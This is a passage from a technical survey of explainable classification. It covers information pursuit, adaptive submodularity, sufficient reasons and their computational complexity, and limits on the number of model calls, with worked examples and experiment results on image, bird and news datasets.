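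No better bound in terms of δ and the entropy alone is possible. For example, take a very long list of outputs in which the first has probability 0.2, the second has a fifth of the remaining probability, and so on. The only queries are of the form "is it output number k?". Information pursuit goes down the list in order, with a one in five chance of a "yes" each time. It averages about 5 queries for an entropy of about 3.6 bits, which is again the factor of 1.39. No other strategy would do noticeably better with these queries, so a high ratio of length to entropy can result from the query set rather than the greedy choice.

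### Where the assumption fails late in a chain

A single δ has to cover the worst step of every chain. Suppose a chain narrows to two similar species, one 99 times as common as the other. The answer to any query that separates them is 99 per cent predictable, so δ is at least 0.49 and the bound rises to more than 12 times the entropy, even if almost no inputs reach that step. The problem does not arise in the bird and animal data, because all outputs are about equally common. The only known way to find δ is to run the strategy and record every split.

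Noisy answers make the late steps harder still. The second theorem in the 2024 paper assumes that each answer is wrong with probability α, independently of the output and of the other errors. The average number of queries needed to reach a chosen confidence is then at most

H(Y) / ( h(½ + δ) − h(α) ),

where δ now describes the noisy answers. Each answer has an entropy of at least h(½ + δ), but h(α) of that is only uncertainty about whether the answer is wrong.

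The guarantee holds only up to a certain confidence. Once one output is nearly certain, the correct answer to any query is nearly certain too, and the assumption fails. A larger δ allows more confidence but weakens the bound. The formulas in the paper give these values when one answer in ten is wrong:

| δ | Bound with perfect answers | Bound with 10% wrong | Highest confidence covered with 10% wrong |
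|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 × H(Y) | 1.88 × H(Y) | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.03 × H(Y) | 1.99 × H(Y) | 93.8% |
| 0.2 | 1.13 × H(Y) | 2.43 × H(Y) | 96.4% |
| 0.3 | 1.39 × H(Y) | 3.95 × H(Y) | 98.4% |
| 0.4 | 2.13 × H(Y) | none | 100% |

With δ = 0.3, the bound for 200 species is about 30 queries, and a user who wants 99 per cent confidence gets no guarantee.

Repeating a query doesn't help if the error is *persistent*, meaning that a repeated test gives the same result. *Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with Noisy Outcomes* (2023) studies this kind of noise. Persistent noise is the natural assumption for explanations, since a network that misreads the belly colour in a photograph will normally misread it the same way again. The assumption of independent errors is harder to accept because, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge, real errors often depend on the output and on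 one another.

### Diminishing returns

Another group of results compares the greedy strategy with the best strategy for the same query set, which is a fairer comparison when the queries are poor. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, base theirs on a condition of diminishing returns. Let Δ(q | s) be the expected benefit of asking query q after the answers s, for some chosen measure of benefit. The measure is *adaptive submodular* if

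Δ(q | s) ≥ Δ(q | s′)

whenever s′ consists of the answers in s and possibly some more. A query's expected benefit can then never rise as answers come in. Their introductory example is placing sensors one at a time, where each new sensor adds less coverage if many already work.

The condition matters because it rules out queries that look useless now but turn out to be valuable later. If expected benefits only shrink and are never negative, at least one available query must be worth at least 1/k of the gap between the current benefit and the total that the best strategy would achieve with k queries. The greedy strategy takes a query at least that good, so each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of its original size, which is less than 1/e, or about 37 per cent, so the greedy strategy achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible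 benefit.

Information gain in bits doesn't satisfy the condition, even with perfect answers. In the toy example, a "no" to feathers raises the gain of the scales query from 0.81 bits to 1 bit. The guarantee for perfect answers uses a different measure, the total probability of the outputs that an answer eliminates. By this measure, the value of the scales query falls from 0.375 to 0.25 after the "no". For yes/no queries with perfect answers, both measures favour the most even split, so they lead to the same strategy and the guarantee carries over to information pursuit.

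When the aim is to identify the output with certainty, Golovin and colleagues give the guarantee as

E|S| ≤ ( ln(1/p_min) + 1 ) · (average length of the best strategy),

where p_min is the probability of the rarest output. For 200 equally common species, the factor is 6.3. The factor grows only logarithmically as the rarest output becomes rarer, and the hardness result above means that no efficient method can improve on logarithmic growth in general.

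*Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni, 2019) reports a flaw in the original proof of the general theorem behind this guarantee, which gave a logarithmic factor. Golovin and Krause replaced it with a weaker result, in which the factor is the square of a logarithm and the conditions are stricter. Esfandiari et al. then proved a logarithmic factor under the original conditions, though with a somewhat larger expression inside the logarithm. The logarithmic growth is therefore secure, but the exact constant of 6.3 is less certain.

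### Answers that are useful only together

When answers are noisy or indirect, two queries can be much more informative together than separately, which can mislead the greedy strategy. It clearly fails on the exclusive-or problem from the previous section once a weak third query is added. In that problem, the output is "yes" exactly when the answers to queries A and B differ. The added query, C, matches the output 60 per cent of the time, with errors unrelated to A and B.

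At the start, A and B have zero gain, as before, and C has a gain of 1 − h(0.6), or about 0.03 bits, so information pursuit selects C. The two possible outputs now have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A and B still have zero gain, because each answer alone is equally likely to be yes or no, whatever the output and the answer to C. A strategy that stops when no query has any gain stops here, with 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the output remaining and a best guess that is wrong 40 per cent of the time. Asking A and B would have determined the output in two queries.

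Information pursuit would do worse with more weak queries. If the query set contained hundreds like C, with independent errors, it would keep choosing them because A and B would have zero gain throughout. Reaching 99 per cent certainty would require 12 more answers for one output than for the other, which takes about 59 queries on average. The 2024 bounds don't cover this example because they require every answer to be a function of the output, apart from errors at one common rate.

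Golovin and colleagues show that the gap between the greedy strategy and the best one can grow without limit. In a picture version of their construction, there are 128 symbols, each a different pattern of seven black or white squares, and half of all pictures are printed in negative. One query asks whether the picture is a negative, and seven others ask whether a particular square is black. Each of these eight queries has zero gain on its own, but together they identify any symbol. There is also a query "is it symbol number k?" for every k, and these have a small gain, so the greedy strategy goes through the symbols one at a time and needs about 64 queries on average instead of 8. Doubling the number of symbols adds one query to the best strategy and doubles the number the greedy strategy needs.

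Another greedy strategy, EC², considers every pair of possible cases with different outputs, where a case is a complete set of answers. It weights each pair by the product of the two cases' probabilities, then asks the query expected to remove the most weight. Ruling out either case removes the pair. The weight removed is adaptive submodular, so a logarithmic guarantee applies, with a factor of 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1, where p_min is the probability of the rarest case.

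In the exclusive-or example with one weak query, EC² also starts with C, which is expected to rule out a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.1875 for A. But A still has a positive value afterwards, so EC² then selects A and B and finishes in three queries. With hundreds of weak queries, however, EC² would select each of them before A. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the rarest complete set of answers becomes extremely improbable, which makes the guarantee's factor very large. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) develops a successor for yes/no answers with independent errors and proves that it needs a near-optimal number of queries compared with the best strategy that achieves a lower error rate.

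Information gain did reasonably well when Golovin and colleagues used it to work out which of four economic theories governed a simulated person's choices between lotteries. For the same number of tests, it identified the right theory less often than a fast approximation of EC², but clearly more often than random selection. Choosing tests by eliminated probability did worse than random selection. When the theories' parameters were also uncertain, information gain did slightly better than the EC² approximation. The bad cases therefore seem to be a risk with particular query sets, especially those in which a hidden condition, such as a negative print, changes the meaning of many answers at once.

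### When to stop

Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2022) give two stopping rules. The first stops when the largest gain among the remaining queries is at or below a threshold. The second, for outputs that the input fully determines, stops when the most probable output has a probability of at least 1 − ε. Under either rule, the condition must also hold after each of the next T queries. They choose T, the patience parameter, by testing different values on held-out data.

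Patience is meant for cases like the exclusive-or. After C, no query has any gain, but with T = 1 the program still makes one more. If that query is A, the gain of B rises from zero to 0.97 bits, and the chain continues to the right output. If the output depended on three queries in the same way, T would have to be at least 2.

This works only if the extra query happens to be useful, and when all gains are zero, the choice of query is arbitrary. If A and B are mixed in with 98 irrelevant queries, choosing at random takes about 34 queries on average to find either one. Patience doesn't help while weak queries like C keep the largest gain above the threshold.

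The rule also has a mild form of selection leakage. As the formula stands, the explanation ends before the extra queries, so the decision to stop there depends on up to T answers that the reader never sees. Including those answers in the explanation would avoid the leakage but add T more queries.

Setting the threshold in the first rule equal to ε does not guarantee that the constraint is met. Both are in bits, but the threshold limits only the gain from one more query, while ε limits all the information that the answers leave out. In the exclusive-or example, the largest gain is zero when the information loss is 0.97 bits. Even without such interactions, ten remaining queries with gains of 0.02 bits each could add up to a loss of 0.2 bits.

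Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove the reverse implication. If the divergence is at most ε for every input, then every later gain is at most Cε, where C is 1 divided by the smallest positive probability of any output given any input. If that probability is 0.001, then C is 1,000, and ε = 0.02 gives a limit of 20 bits, though a yes/no query can gain at most 1 bit. The proof also assumes that inputs with the same answers have the same set of possible outputs. For a deterministic classifier, this is true only once the answers determine the output.

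The second rule is easier to interpret. If the estimated probabilities are right, stopping at 99 per cent confidence means that the best guess disagrees with the classifier at most 1 per cent of the time. However, the ε in this rule is a probability of error, not an amount of information. Like the average constraint, the rule also works poorly for rare outputs. For the tumour classifier in the previous section, with T = 0 and ε = 0.01, it stops before the first query.

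So neither rule guarantees that the average loss will stay within a chosen limit. A user who needs to meet such a limit can run the strategy on held-out inputs, estimate the average loss, and lower the threshold until the estimate is small enough.

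## Theory: guarantees for every input and the cost in model calls

A strategy that keeps its average information loss within the limit can still explain a particular decision badly. A *sufficient reason* is a set of feature values from a single input that guarantees the classifier's decision, whatever values the other features take. Researchers usually look for such sets by running or analysing an existing classifier, so they need to limit the number of model calls as well as the explanation length.

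### Sufficient reasons

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, define the term as follows. Let f be the classifier, x the input and S a set of features. S is a sufficient reason for the decision f(x) if

f(x_S ; z) = f(x) for every z,

where x_S stands for the input's own values on S and z for any values of the remaining features. Complexity theorists call such a set a *certificate*. A feature can be a pixel or a word, or the answer to a query.

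Suppose a classifier approves a loan if the applicant has an income and either a guarantor or savings. For an applicant with all three, income and a guarantor together are a sufficient reason for approval, because savings then make no difference. Income and savings together are another sufficient reason, but no single feature is enough. For an applicant without an income, "no income" is by itself a sufficient reason for the rejection.

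A query chain for the same classifier can be longer than the smallest sufficient reason. The best strategy asks about income first, stops if there is none, and otherwise asks about the guarantor and then, if necessary, savings. An applicant with an income and savings but no guarantor gets all three queries, though the answers on income and savings would be enough. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the chains average 1.75 queries and the smallest sufficient reasons average 1.5 features. A strategy has to choose each query before it has the answer, whereas a method that looks for sufficient reasons can use the whole input. That would ordinarily allow selection leakage, but it does no harm here because the values in a sufficient reason fix the decision however they were chosen.

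The guarantee is also stricter than zero information loss because a sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of values, including absurd ones, while a chain with no loss has to settle the decision only for inputs that occur in practice. If the explanation of "dog" consists of the pixels of a dog's head, the decision has to stay "dog" even when a large cat fills the rest of the picture. A sufficient reason for an image may therefore need most of the pixels.

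### Allowing a few exceptions

A relaxed version lets the decision change for a small share e of the completions:

P( f(y) ≠ f(x) | y_S = x_S ) ≤ e,

where y is a random input. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, studied this version for yes/no features. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* shows that, for a yes/no classifier, such a set is exactly one with distortion of at most e/2, so the smallest sets trace out a rate-distortion curve. Sufficient reasons are the case e = 0.

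In the loan example with all combinations equally likely, allowing an error of e = 0.25 shortens the explanation from two features to income alone, since three of the four completions still lead to approval. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, remark that allowing an error of 1 per cent can reduce the explanation to one feature even when the only exact sufficient reason contains every feature.

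For example, a classifier with eleven yes/no features might output "yes" when feature 1 is "yes", except when exactly one of the other ten is "no". For the input in which all eleven are "yes", fixing feature 1 alone preserves the decision for 1,014 of the 1,024 completions, or 99 per cent. But changing any single feature reverses the decision, so an exact sufficient reason has to include all eleven.

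For the same classifier, adding nine of the other ten features to the explanation raises the error from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, because only one feature remains free and the decision changes whenever that feature is "no". This can't happen with an exact sufficient reason, which always stays sufficient when features are added. With the relaxed version, a method therefore can't find the smallest set by starting with a large one and discarding features until the error gets too high.

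In bits, an error of e means a divergence of log₂(1/(1 − e)) for that input, or about 0.014 bits at 1 per cent. This resembles the strict limit on information loss for every input, except that the probability here depends on how one draws the random completions. Wäldchen and colleagues treat the features as independent and equally likely to be yes or no, which would fill the free part of a photograph with random noise.

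The best-known method for finding relaxed sets is *anchors*, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018. It estimates the probability that the decision holds by calling the model on randomly altered copies of the input, drawn from a distribution the user can choose. At each step, it greedily adds the feature that most increases this estimate, until the estimate is high enough.

Like information pursuit, the greedy anchors algorithm can fail on the exclusive-or of two features, because neither feature improves the estimate alone. Blanc, Lange and Tan note that in the worst case it includes every irrelevant feature. They add that an extension that keeps several candidate sets at once fails on similar examples.

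### How hard it is to find the smallest set

Finding the smallest relaxed set is hard because there are many sets to search, and each one requires counting the completions that keep the decision. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that this problem is complete for NP^PP, a complexity class that contains NP and the problems that require this kind of counting. They also consider an easier version that only has to distinguish sets above the required probability from sets clearly below it. Random sampling can then replace exact counting, though the search over sets remains hard. About 18,000 random completions are enough to estimate a probability to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, however many features there are.

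Even finding a nearly smallest set is hard in the worst case. Listing all d features gives a set at most d times as large as the smallest. Blanc, Lange and Tan report that Wäldchen and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee even the slightly better factor of d^0.99.

These results allow any classifier that a circuit of logic gates can compute, but for some simpler models the smallest exact set is easy to find. A linear classifier, for example, adds up points and compares the total with a threshold. To find the smallest set that explains an approval, one calculates the most points each feature could lose if its value changed, then keeps features one by one, starting with the largest possible loss, until the rest together can't bring the total below the threshold.

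*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) extends this idea to *generalised additive models*, which add up one function per feature instead of a fixed number of points. If each feature has only a few possible values, one can try them all to find the largest possible loss, whatever the functions are. If features can take any value in a range, the search is still easy for smooth piecewise polynomials but intractable when each function is a neural network or a collection of boosted trees, because finding the worst value of even one feature is then hard. This dependence on the type of input is somewhat surprising, because many practitioners regard additive models as interpretable in general.

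The table combines results from both papers. "Polynomial" means that an efficient method exists. The other entries are classes of problems with no known efficient method. coNP-complete problems require ruling out every possible counterexample. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems add a search in which each candidate needs such a check, and #P-complete problems involve counting.

| Model | Check whether a set is sufficient | Find the smallest sufficient set | Calculate the share of completions that keep the decision |
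|---|---|---|---|
| One linear model | polynomial | polynomial | #P-complete |
| One decision tree | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Additive model, few values per feature | polynomial | polynomial | #P-complete |
| Ensemble of linear models or of trees | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | #P-complete |
| Neural network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | #P-complete |

In a single decision tree, the questions along an input's branch give a sufficient reason, but some may be unnecessary, and finding the smallest set is hard. For the relaxed version, *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) avoids this difficulty by loosening the definition further. It shows how to efficiently find a set from which no feature can be dropped, though a different set might be smaller. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) continues this work under the same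 assumption that features are independent and evenly distributed.

An *ensemble* combines the votes of several models. Bassan, Amir and colleagues find that using fewer models can help, depending on their type, but that using smaller ones doesn't remove the difficulty. With linear models, checking a set is already intractable for two models, and finding the smallest set is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for five. With decision trees, a check takes roughly mᵏ steps for k trees with m final branches each. Three trees with 100 final branches each give a million combinations, which a computer can handle, while 100 such trees give 10²⁰⁰. They advise using a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones. Even then, finding the smallest set remains NP-hard, as it is for one tree.

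These results all concern the worst case, so the table doesn't rule out finding explanations with guarantees in practice. Programs that solve logical formulas have done so for real tree ensembles, but they need the model's internal structure, which the owner of a commercial classifier may not disclose.

### What model calls alone can achieve

Without further assumptions, someone who sees only a classifier's outputs can't verify an exact sufficient reason unless they check every completion, because any one of them could change the classification. With 20 free yes/no features, there are about a million completions. Checking a relaxed set takes far fewer queries because the completions can be sampled, but that leaves open which sets to check.

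Blanc, Lange and Tan give a method with a guarantee for any classifier on yes/no features. Its central quantity is *noise sensitivity*, the probability that the output changes when each feature of a random input has a small chance of being redrawn. The method estimates this from model calls and proceeds as follows:

1. For each feature, estimate how much noise sensitivity would fall on average if that feature were fixed.
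2. Add the feature with the largest fall to the explanation, and fix it at the value it has in the input.
3. Repeat with the remaining features until the explanation reaches a set length.
4. Draw random completions and check that the error is at most e. If it isn't, report failure.

Like information pursuit, the method follows one branch of a decision tree that may be too large to build. Its different measure of progress lets it solve the exclusive-or. If each feature has a 10 per cent chance of being redrawn, the output changes 9.5 per cent of the time. Fixing either relevant feature reduces this to 5 per cent, while fixing an irrelevant one leaves it at 9.5. So the method picks both relevant features immediately, though neither alone gives any information about the output.

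The theorem guarantees that the method succeeds for all but a chosen share of inputs. The explanation length and the number of calls are both at most polynomial in the average size of the smallest exact sufficient reasons and in the reciprocals of the two permitted failure rates. The number of calls, but not the length, also depends polynomially on the number of features.

This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because the method may fail on some inputs and its bound on explanation length depends on an average over all inputs rather than on the smallest set for the input at hand. With both failure rates at 10 per cent, the bound is about 10⁵⁷ times the sixth power of the average size, apart from constant factors. No classifier has that many features, so the bound doesn't limit explanation length in practice at such settings, although the method may do much better than its bound. The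 proof also requires uniformly random inputs, which its authors name as the main limitation. It therefore shows that no general barrier rules out such a method, but it can't be used to predict the number of calls needed for photographs or medical records.

### A lower limit on the number of calls

Information theory gives the opposite bound. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) treats the search for an explanation as communication over a noisy channel. The message is the explanation, for example which k of d features matter. For each query, the explanation method masks some features by replacing them with a neutral value, calls the model and records the output, which carries a little information about the message. The method must then decode the message from the outputs.

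If every set of k features is equally likely, the message contains

H = log₂ (number of ways to choose k features out of d)

bits. Choosing 5 features out of 100 takes about 26 bits, and choosing 5 out of 1,000 takes about 43. Let C be the *capacity*, the largest average amount of information that one call can provide. T calls provide at most T·C bits, so reliable recovery requires

T ≥ H / C.

The argument parallels the one for the lower bound on explanation length, with C bits per call in place of one bit per answer. Karakaya and Ercetin also derive what information theorists call a *strong converse*. If an explanation requires more than C bits per call, the probability of recovering it exactly falls towards zero as the problem grows, and neither more computing power nor better-chosen masks can prevent this.

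To calculate C, they assume that the output is the sum of the unmasked features' weights plus random noise. A neural network usually returns the same output for the same input, so in practice most of this "noise" would be the difference between the network's output and the sum. If the sum has variance V across possible explanations and the noise has variance σ², a call provides at most ½·log₂(1 + V/σ²) bits.

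Their main experiment simulates this model with 12 features, of which 2 have non-zero weights, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The weights come from a normal distribution with variance 1, and the masks are random. The task is to identify the two relevant features exactly. There are 66 possible pairs, so the message has about 6 bits. The experiment compares three ways of decoding the same outputs:

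- Optimal decoding fits the weights for each of the 66 pairs and keeps the pair with the best fit.
- Lasso, a form of linear regression that pushes most weights to zero, stands in for LIME.
- Ordinary least squares, which fits all 12 weights freely, stands in for KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates scores by regression on masked inputs.

Optimal decoding goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at about the number of calls where the estimated information in the outputs reaches the size of the message. Lasso needs more calls, and least squares needs the most, as expected, since it can't determine 12 weights from fewer than 12 outputs. So for some numbers of calls, the outputs contain enough information to identify the features, but the standard regressions still often miss them. Optimal decoding isn't a practical replacement because the number of sets to try grows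 too quickly with the number of features. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose 5 features out of 1,000.

The limit can be much too low. In the experiment's model, a call provides up to 3.8 bits, so the formula allows two calls, but at least four are necessary if the masks are fixed in advance. Two masks can treat a feature in only four ways (masked in both, in one or the other, or in neither), so some of the 12 features would be masked identically, and no method could tell them apart. The formula allows too few calls because the 3.8 bits include information about how large the weights are, not just which features have them. Reliable recovery is impossible with fewer calls than the limit, but exceeding the limit does little to guarantee it when the number of calls is small.

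Another experiment divides a photograph of an astronaut into more and more segments while keeping the number of calls at 300. In place of a classifier, it uses a simple function that adds up the brightness of the face region, with some noise. The recovered explanation matches the true region well when there are far fewer than 150 segments, but the match collapses as the number approaches 300. Karakaya and Ercetin attribute this to the limit, since more segments mean a longer message. The regression probably contributes too, because 300 outputs can't determine more than 300 separate weights.

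Their result on interactions between features may matter more for real networks. When they add terms that depend on pairs of features and remove all noise, both regressions still make errors, even when the interactions are fairly weak. A linear fit can't represent such interactions, so the scores can be wrong even when every output is exact.

### ReX, a search that uses only model calls

The ReX program, which Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, describe, looks directly for a small set of pixels that is enough for the classifier's label. It doesn't fit a linear model. For each image, it works like this:

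1. Divide the image into four rectangles at random. Run the classifier on every combination of them, with the rest of the image masked.
2. Score each rectangle by the smallest combination containing it that keeps the original label. A rectangle that is enough alone scores 1, and two that are needed together score ½ each.
3. Divide the rectangles of a successful combination into four again and repeat. If two rectangles are needed together, leave one intact while dividing the other.
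4. Stop when the rectangles contain fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same score.
5. Repeat the whole procedure from 20 random starting divisions and average the scores for each pixel.
6. Starting from a fully masked image, restore pixels in order of score until the classifier returns the original label.

In the worst case, the number of calls grows in proportion to the number of pixels. By default, ReX makes far fewer calls because it refines only the smallest successful combination at each stage. If each stage kept a quarter of the area, an image of 224 by 224 pixels would need about seven stages, and the 20 repetitions would take roughly 2,000 calls. Restoring the pixels one by one takes more calls. On the researchers' graphics processor, the whole process took about six seconds per image.

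Across four collections of images, the explanations covered on average 3 to 4 per cent of the image for ResNet50 and ConvNext, and 14 to 22 per cent for ViT. The length of an explanation therefore depends heavily on the classifier, even when the search and the images are the same. One picture of a starfish had four separate explanations, each enough for the label, just as the loan applicant had two sufficient reasons. In a picture of a bus, the rear tyre was enough for the label, but the front tyre was enough only with a small piece of the rear one.

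ReX tests a much weaker condition than a sufficient reason has to meet. It confirms the label for only one completion, in which every other pixel has the masking value. A different background could change the label, and a masked image may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The set of pixels ReX returns also isn't guaranteed to be the smallest. Chockler and colleagues prove that finding a minimal set exactly is intractable even under their definition, so they use a shortcut that assumes important pixels lie in important rectangles. They say that this assumption can fail in principle, especially for images designed to fool a classifier, but that they haven't seen it fail in practice.

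### Why a short explanation can be costly to find

*The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) shows that finding an exact sufficient reason can take many model calls even when a short one exists. Suppose every input of a yes/no classifier has a sufficient reason with at most k of its n features. For an arbitrary classifier, finding one for a given input can take on the order of 2ᵏ calls, or about a million when k = 20.

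A classifier is *monotone* if changing a feature from "no" to "yes" can never turn a "yes" decision into a "no". For such a classifier, checking a proposed explanation of a "yes" takes one call instead of exponentially many, because it is enough to test the least favourable completion, in which every other feature is set to "no".

Gupta and Manoj (2022), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions*, use this to find a sufficient reason by repeated halving. Their algorithm lists the input's "yes" features and finds the shortest initial stretch that still gives "yes" when every other feature is set to "no". The stretch fails without its last feature, so the algorithm keeps that feature and searches the earlier part of the list for the next one. With 1,000 features and k = 5, this takes about 55 calls. An older method, which tests in turn whether each feature can be dropped, takes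 up to 1,000. Blanc, Koch and colleagues had already proved that no method can use fewer than about k·log n calls, so the halving method is optimal apart from a constant factor.

However, k is large enough for the input that needs the longest explanation, and a particular input may have a shorter one. Gupta and Manoj show that finding the shortest explanation can take a very large number of calls, even for monotone classifiers. Suppose an input has 20 features, all "yes", and the classifier outputs "yes" when more than ten features are "yes" and "no" when fewer than ten are. When exactly ten are "yes", it outputs "yes" only for one secret combination. Any eleven features are then a sufficient reason, so finding one of that size takes no search. The secret combination is the only sufficient reason with ten features. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten features out of 20, and a call that tests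 the wrong ten rules out only that choice. To have an even chance of shortening the explanation from eleven features to ten, a method needs at least 92,378 calls.

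## Experiments: how many queries classifiers need

To choose a query, information pursuit needs the probability of each answer for each label, given the answers so far. In the toy example, these probabilities came from a small table. For photographs and headlines, a program must estimate them from training data, and poor estimates can make explanations too long, too short or wrong. In all the experiments in this section, the task is to predict the true label, not the output of an existing classifier.

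### Estimating the gains with a generative model

In their 2022 system, Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimate the probabilities with a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks that describe each input by a short list of hidden numbers, z. The encoder works out plausible values of z from an input's label and answers. The decoder works in the opposite direction and gives the probability of every answer from z and the label. For a handwritten digit, z might reflect the slant and thickness of the strokes. The model assumes that the answers are independent for any given z and label y:

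p(answers, z, y) = p(y) · p(z) · Π p(q(x) | z, y).

To choose the first query, the program draws many values of z at random and averages the decoder's probabilities over them. This gives a table of answers against labels for each query, which the program uses to calculate the expected gain.

Later queries are harder, because the answers so far make some values of z more plausible than others. If the first patches of a digit show a slanted stroke, the program should expect slanted strokes elsewhere too. It finds suitable values by *Langevin sampling*, which repeatedly applies the rule

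z_new = z + η · ∇U(z) + √(2η) · noise,

where U(z) = log p(answers so far | z, y) + log p(z), η is a small step size and ∇U(z) is the direction in which U rises fastest. The middle term pulls z towards values that fit the answers. The noise stops z from settling on the single best value, so that over many steps z visits plausible values about as often as their probability warrants. Averaging the decoder's output over these values gives the new tables.

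Neighbouring image patches share pixels, so their answers can't be independent given any z. For images, the autoencoder therefore models single pixels, and the program multiplies the probabilities of a patch's unseen pixels.

### The first measurements

Three of the five tasks are to sort black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels into ten classes. The images show handwritten digits (MNIST), handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST) or clothes (FashionMNIST), and each query reveals a patch of 3 by 3 pixels at one of 676 positions. The other two tasks are to identify the 200 bird species from their 312 attributes and to sort news items into ten topics. For the news items, each query asks whether one of 1,000 words occurs.

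The first query on an image of a 6 revealed a vertical stroke near the centre, which made 1 the most probable digit. The next patch, about three pixels lower, contained a horizontal stroke, which left 2, 3, 6 and 8 as candidates. Two more patches raised the probability of a 6 above 90 per cent.

The table gives the averages. The decision tree uses the same queries, and the unrestricted black box is the best network the researchers found that is given the full input.

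| | Average length | Accuracy at stopping | Accuracy with all answers | Decision tree | Unrestricted black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.2 of 676 | 96.78% | 99.05% | 90.23% | 99.83% |
| KMNIST | 12.9 of 676 | 91.02% | 94.25% | 78.00% | 98.83% |
| FashionMNIST | 14.5 of 676 | 85.60% | 87.56% | 80.80% | 96.70% |
| Birds | 14.7 of 312 | 76.73% | 76.80% | 68.80% | 82.70% |
| News topics | 199.3 of 1,000 | 71.21% | 71.72% | 63.00% | 86.45% |

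A small share of the queries gives nearly the same accuracy as all of them. On the bird dataset, the other 297 attributes add less than a tenth of a percentage point to accuracy. The researchers set each stopping threshold where the curve of test accuracy against explanation length bends, so the reported lengths are somewhat favourable.

For the three image tasks, the program stopped when it estimated the probability of one label at 99 per cent or more. If those estimates were right, about 1 per cent of the predictions would be wrong, but on FashionMNIST more than 14 per cent were. The program can have run out of patches before reaching 99 per cent on few of those images, because it used only 14.5 queries on average. Its probability estimates were therefore far too high.

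This also affects the explanation lengths. A conventional network that sees every black-and-white patch classifies only 88.43 per cent of the clothing images correctly. If that is close to the best possible, a program with accurate probabilities would fall short of 99 per cent confidence on more than one image in ten. It would go through all 676 patches for each of those images, which would push the average length above 67. So this model became confident after an average of 14.5 patches, far fewer than it would need to justify that confidence.

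Information pursuit identified the bird species after 7.70 queries on average when all answers were correct, close to the minimum of 7.64. When a neural network answered from photographs, the method took nearly twice as many queries and was still wrong almost a quarter of the time. The comparison is rough because the stopping rules differ (the 2022 system stopped when no query had an expected gain above 0.007), but unreliable answers are probably the main reason for the difference.

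Classifying news by topic takes by far the most queries, although ten topics have an entropy of at most 3.3 bits. A news item contains only 8.6 of the 1,000 words on average, so nearly every answer is "no". A word that occurs in 0.86 per cent of items, the average for these words, gives at most 0.07 bits. In one example the program made 125 queries. The first "yes", for "eat", suggested food or wellness, and later ones for "citi" (the stem of "city"), "visit" and "york" changed the prediction to travel. Few readers would go through 125 answers, and the researchers' illustration shows only the 20 that changed the probabilities most.

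### What the number of queries leaves out

Explanation length also depends on how much each query reveals. Chattopadhyay and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with four patch sizes, again stopping at 99 per cent confidence:

| Patch size | Average number of queries |
|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 21.1 |
| 2 × 2 | 9.6 |
| 3 × 3 | 5.2 |
| 4 × 4 | 4.6 |

The largest patches gave the shortest explanations but showed the reader 54.7 pixels on average, compared with 21.1 for single-pixel queries. In the extreme case, one query could reveal the whole image, giving an explanation of length one that explains nothing. The researchers settled on 3 by 3 patches because these can show an edge, unlike single pixels, while larger patches mix several features. They relied on their own judgement for this choice and didn't base it on a test with readers. Because patch size affects explanation length, lengths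 are comparable only between methods that use the same query set.

### Training a network to pick the next query

The 2022 system is slow because it computes the gain of every query at every step. In 2023, Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced this calculation with two networks, in a method they call *variational information pursuit*. A *querier* takes the answers so far and selects the next query, and a classifier takes the answers, including the new one, and returns a probability for each label. Training minimises the average KL divergence between the label's distribution given the full input and the classifier's prediction.

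Nothing in this objective mentions information gain, yet the best querier makes exactly the greedy choice. To see why, fix the answers so far, s, and let P̃ be the classifier's prediction after one more query q. The quantity to minimise is

E[ D( p(Y | X) ‖ P̃(Y | q(X), s) ) ],

averaged over all inputs that give the answers s. Inserting the correct distribution p(Y | q(X), s) into the logarithm, once above and once below the line, splits this into two parts:

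I(X; Y | q(X), s) + E[ D( p(Y | q(X), s) ‖ P̃(Y | q(X), s) ) ].

The second part measures the classifier's error, and it is zero when the classifier gives the correct probabilities. The first part is the information about the label that the input still holds after the new answer. Because the answer is itself a function of the input,

I(X; Y | q(X), s) = I(X; Y | s) − I(q(X); Y | s).

The term I(X; Y | s) is the same for every query, so we minimize the total by choosing the query with the largest gain, I(q(X); Y | s), which is the rule of information pursuit.

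In the toy example, the first part is 0.75 bits if the querier starts with feathers, 0.94 for scales and 1.21 for retractable claws, so training favours feathers. Ordinary labelled examples are enough for training, even if p(Y | X) is unknown, because the divergence equals the classifier's average cross-entropy loss minus H(Y | X), which neither network can change.

The proof requires networks flexible enough to make the best choice after every possible set of answers. That is a great deal to ask. With 312 yes/no queries, each of which can be answered "yes", answered "no" or not yet asked, there are about 10¹⁴⁹ combinations. Training therefore depends on which combinations the networks see, and it proceeds in two stages:

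1. For each training input, pick a number of queries at random, then pick that many queries at random and use their answers as the history.
2. Once the querier has learnt something, let it choose the queries for the history itself, and go on training with those.

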